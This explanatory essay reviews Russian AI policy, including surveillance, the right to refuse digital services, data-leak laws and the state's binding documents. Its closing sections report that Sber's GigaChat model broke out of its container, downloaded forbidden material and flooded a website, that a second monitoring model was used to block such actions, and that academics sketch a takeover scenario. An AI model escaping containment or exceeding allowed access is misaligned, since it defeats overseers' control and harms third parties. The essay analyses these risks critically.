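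The calculation is also open to abuse, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI, so any estimate rests on assumptions. One shortcut is to add up the savings that companies report, and the AI Alliance's planned method for measuring AI's "financial effect" could encourage this. Such a total could pass 11.2 trillion roubles while the economy grew by much less, because company savings don't necessarily add to GDP. If a bank replaces some of its clerks with software, its wage bill falls and its profits rise. GDP counts both wages and profits, so it rises only if the bank produces more or the clerks find other productive work.

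## Does the state neglect the risks of AI?

The charge of neglect is about half right. Russian leaders have acknowledged the risks of AI for years. The 2019 strategy contains principles on rights, safety and transparency, but they rarely require a particular official or company to do anything. The stricter rules mostly cover data leaks, schooling and companies' experiments, and do little to restrain the police and security services.

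### What Ashmanov has warned about

Ashmanov's fullest recorded statement on risk comes from the Human Rights Council's online round table in 2020. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes him as saying, "Without a smartphone, we literally become stripped of our rights." He seems to mean that as services move online, people who can't or won't use a smartphone keep their legal rights but lose the means to exercise them. For example, a patient with a right to treatment may struggle to get it if the clinic only takes bookings through an app.

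He proposed stronger information security laws, including a right to protect one's digital identity, which he described as "essentially the right to stop using digital technology as such".

He also objected to an experiment in Perm, a city near the Urals, where companies had installed cameras and tracking systems in schools. The stated purpose was to prevent school shootings, but he apparently regarded this as a pretext. He argued that pupils need personal space and that the mass collection of data about them violated "a whole list of human rights".

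The danger was real, though. A year later, a student shot six people dead at Perm State University. "Pretext" is therefore a harsh word, although the shooting doesn't show that tracking every pupil would prevent such attacks.

The Perm case also shows a gap in Ashmanov's remedy, a right to stop using technology. That right helps people who would rather visit an office than open an app, but it doesn't help a pupil in front of a camera, because the pupil isn't the one using the technology. The pupil needs limits on what the school and its suppliers may collect.

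Ashmanov's warning about a mass phone shutdown is about dependence on technology that others control. The state does not seem to neglect this risk, since technological sovereignty is one of the strategy's binding principles. But sovereign AI moves power from foreign companies to Russian ones and to the state, so it could make the surveillance problem worse.

A search found no dated statements by Ashmanov on data leaks, the trade in personal data or automated decisions, and no transcript of him raising AI risks with Putin at a Council meeting.

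### Who would run a digital totalitarianism?

"Digital totalitarianism" is the label for Ashmanov's warning that data collection and automated decisions could give their operators unchecked power over citizens. No dated statement was found in which he explains the phrase, so which operators he means can only be inferred from his other remarks.

Those remarks are mostly about companies. Companies put up the cameras in Perm, and Yandex sold the voice assistants he criticised in 2024. He has accused the authorities of trying to solve social problems by technical means, which is a charge of bad judgement rather than oppression. The right to stop using digital technology would apply to both companies and the state. He does not criticise the police or the security services in any of these remarks.

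Other critics focus on the security services. In *Human Rights and New Technology in Russia* (2023), a submission to the UN, the Russian rights groups OVD-Info and Roskomsvoboda complained that the country had no standards for applying new technologies. They found violations particularly common in facial recognition and online censorship. Kerimi, a doctoral candidate at the Technical University of Munich, co-wrote an article which found that Russia's approach to AI grants "extensive powers" to security and law enforcement bodies. In *Digital transformation in Russia*, Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024) describe a shift in digital policy from serving citizens towards protecting state interests and national security.

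According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, said that his staff already use biometric software to process terabytes of video quickly and that it had identified hundreds of suspects. The committee also uses AI to look for people it suspects of "extremist" activity. Russian authorities apply that word to peaceful opponents as well as violent ones, so better software gives them more power over both.

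If digital totalitarianism is a serious danger in Russia, these agencies are the most likely to cause it, but Ashmanov's recorded warnings hardly address them. His ties to the state and the military may partly explain this. He also has a business interest in monitoring through his company Kribrum.

### The right to refuse

The Human Rights Council took up a remedy very like Ashmanov's. Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues (2024), in *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий* ("The Right to Refuse Digital Technologies"), quote the report on digital rights that the Council presented in late 2021. According to the report, citizens may refuse to deal with the state and society electronically, without giving a reason. It also rejected the idea that a technological revolution changes human nature, morality or basic rights. Ashmanov's part in writing the report is unclear.

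Fedotov, who chaired the Council before Fadeyev, and his co-authors trace the idea to an Orthodox Christian movement of the early 2000s, whose members feared that taxpayer numbers were the seal of the Antichrist. In 2006 the state gave in and let most individuals leave the number off their tax documents.

The state has gone further in education. Since 1 September 2024, schools and other educational institutions have had a binding duty to teach without e-learning if a student applies to refuse it. This is close to what Ashmanov asked for in 2020, though it wouldn't require schools to remove cameras from corridors.

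By contrast, officials announced in December 2023 that the whole health system would move to electronic medical records in 2024.

Fedotov and colleagues also surveyed more than 200 people who had registered for a media law conference in 2023. The questions covered subjects such as driverless vehicles, AI in recruitment and chatbots in public services, and on most of them respondents preferred the options that let people refuse the technology. The researchers admit that the sample wasn't representative. They want people to have a right to talk to a human being instead of a chatbot, which would be awkward for Ashmanov's chatbot company, Nanosemantics.

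A right to refuse costs money because it requires keeping paper forms and the staff who process them. It can also fail if the alternative is so slow that nobody chooses it. Still, it is a sensible protection for old people, poor people and anyone whose phone breaks.

### Have data leaks come under control?

The state was slow to act on leaks. In November 2024, Sber's deputy chairman Stanislav Kuznetsov said that about 90% of Russian adults had some personal data in the public domain, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Personal data of 90% of adult Russians publicly available due to leaks* (2024). Sber's analysts found that most leaks came from online shops and medical institutions. Meanwhile, the state was moving every patient's records into electronic form.

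Thieves copy databases, and fraudsters use them to sound convincing on the phone. An AI programme can add to this danger if it encourages institutions to collect and pool more data, and better access to data is one of the strategy's six tasks.

In May 2025 Russia made it a crime to steal and publish personal data, and introduced fines for companies that let it leak. By the end of the year officials were saying the measures had worked. Sergei Boyarsky, who heads the parliamentary committee on information policy, said the number of leaks had fallen thirteenfold from 2024, and Putin said losses from telephone fraud were down by 33%.

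Maria Kolomychenko of the Carnegie Endowment points out that nobody can reliably confirm the leak figures, because many companies hide hacks to protect their reputations. The new fines give companies another reason to hide hacks, so some of the thirteenfold fall may reflect reduced reporting. But the law does impose real duties, so the charge that the state neglects this risk is much weaker now than it was before 2025.

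### Which documents bind anyone?

The 2019 strategy makes its principles compulsory for whoever carries it out. They include:

- protecting human rights and freedoms, including the right to work;
- a ban on using AI to harm people or organisations deliberately, along with a duty to prevent and minimise other harm;
- transparency, meaning that AI's workings should be explainable and that users should have access to information about the algorithms.

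The principles are respectable, but they don't name anyone a citizen could complain to or set a penalty for breaking them. A ministry could claim that it had minimised the risks, and outsiders would have no standard for checking the claim.

The strategy's account of opacity has a similar weakness. It accepts that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, so people can question and overturn their results, but it treats this mainly as a cause of low trust that could hold the technology back. That is a developer's concern, whereas someone whom software has wrongly flagged as a suspect is mainly concerned with getting the decision reversed.

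The 2006 law on personal data is more useful here. Its Article 16 bans decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing, unless the person agrees in writing or a federal law allows it. These exceptions are wide, since a bank can put a consent clause in its forms and parliament can pass a law allowing any agency to make such decisions.

The 2024 update added a definition of "trusted" AI technologies, which have to meet safety standards and rule out harm to people or violations of their basic rights. The definition is better understood as an aspiration, since no developer can rule out harm completely and no large language model could qualify under a literal reading.

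The industry's AI ethics code of October 2021 encourages developers to tell people when they are dealing with AI in matters that affect their rights, and to let them end the interaction. This again resembles Ashmanov's remedy, but the code is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

The laws on experimental legal regimes relax some protections and add others. A law of April 2020 set up a five-year AI experiment in Moscow and loosened the rules on processing anonymised personal data, including health data. Anonymisation is weaker protection than it sounds, because someone who combines several datasets can often work out whose record it is. A second law, from July 2020, opened experimental regimes to companies across the country. Parliament amended it in 2024 to require participants to insure their liability for harm. This requirement does more to address risk than most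 of the other documents, because insurance compensates victims and gives insurers a reason to ask about safety.

| Document | Protection | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data law, 2006 | Limits on purely automated decisions | Yes, with wide exceptions |
| National AI Strategy, 2019 | Rights, safety and transparency | On those who carry it out, but the principles set no penalty |
| Experimental regimes law, 2020 | Liability insurance, since the 2024 amendment | Yes, for companies in the experiments |
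| AI ethics code, 2021 | Telling users about AI and letting them stop | No |
| 2024 update | Definition of trusted AI | Sets a standard, but no penalty |
| Education rule, 2024 | Teaching without e-learning on request | Yes, for educational institutions |
| Data leak law, 2025 | Criminal penalties and fines | Yes |

A general law on AI may follow. A draft published on 18 March 2026 covers the development, introduction and use of AI systems, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI Law in Russia"). The draft is the first Russian bill to deal with AI as a whole, and the AI Alliance claims a key role in writing it. Its value to citizens will depend on whether it includes rights of appeal and penalties, and whether these apply to state agencies as well as companies.

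Putin has acknowledged the risks. In 2017 he spoke of AI's "colossal" opportunities and of threats that were hard to predict. In October 2025 he told a conference of ombudsmen that digital technology, including AI, carried "rather serious risks", and that Russia was consistently taking measures to protect digital rights, according to Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth, while bearing serious risks* (2025).

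### Sber's answer on runaway AI

Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, told the state news outlet Vesti in October 2026 that talk of AI escaping its tasks began as public relations by American companies. He said these companies liked to boast of a model clever enough to deceive its creators, and now exaggerate the danger to explain to investors why profits haven't arrived.

He then said that Sber's own model, GigaChat, does the same things. It has broken out of its container, downloaded things it shouldn't have from the internet and flooded a website with requests. Frolov considers this manageable, like any other software bug. Developers keep the model in a "harness", which may include a second AI model that checks the first one's actions and blocks the bad ones.

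The admission damages his argument. Sber is a profitable Russian bank with no American investors to impress, so if its model also breaks out of containers, American publicists can't have invented the behaviour. They may still exaggerate it, but delaying a model's training is an expensive way to get publicity, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

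The comparison with bugs also understates the risk. A programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line in ordinary software, but neural networks have no such line, as the strategy acknowledged when it called them extremely hard to interpret. A harness is worth having, although it works only while the second model detects what the first is doing.

Sber does take security seriously. In July 2026 it published an updated threat model for AI systems, which CNews reported lists 37 threats and 51 ways of carrying them out. For each threat, the model gives the possible consequences, the parts of the system involved and the stage of the system's life cycle at which the threat arises. Other companies can use it free of charge. But it is a cybersecurity guide and puts no legal duty on anyone, including Sber.

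### Has Ashmanov spoken about loss of control?

A search found no statement by Ashmanov on losing control of advanced AI. His recorded concern is with people who use technology to watch or exclude others. That danger grows when AI does what its owners want, whereas loss of control means that it doesn't. The two problems also need different remedies. A right to refuse digital services wouldn't stop a model that has escaped onto the internet, and perfect controls on AI would only make a surveillance system follow its owners' instructions more reliably.

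Other Russians do discuss loss of control. Vladimir Ivanov and Georgy Malinetsky, both at the Academy of Sciences, describe a catastrophic scenario in *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* ("The Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence", 2026). In it, people first teach AI, then the two learn from each other, and finally AI gains a strategic advantage and turns people into its servants. They expect that some people would side with AI because it was winning, so it would not seize power by itself. This brings their fear closer to Ashmanov's.

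They want the state to apply the ordinary mathematics of risk. The expected value of a project is S = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ, where each p is the probability of an outcome and each x is the gain or loss it would bring. They complain that leaders often leave out outcomes that they themselves consider almost impossible.

Suppose a project has a 99% chance of gaining 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 2,000. Its expected value is 9.9 − 20, or −10.1. An official who ignores the unlikely outcome sees a gain of about 10 and approves it. Nobody knows the real probabilities for advanced AI, though, so the formula can show why it is wrong to ignore a disaster but not how much to spend on preventing one.

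Ivanov and Malinetsky propose giving AI a clearly defined list of jobs and keeping it in the role of an assistant. They do not oppose state spending on AI, and complain that Russia's funding is 350 times smaller than China's.

Russian experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is. Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and AI at HSE University's computer science faculty, told RT in October 2026 that the threats are real but that effective international control would be extremely difficult. Experts in an RT article that December thought AI was unlikely to harm humanity, though they accepted that its true capabilities are still unclear.
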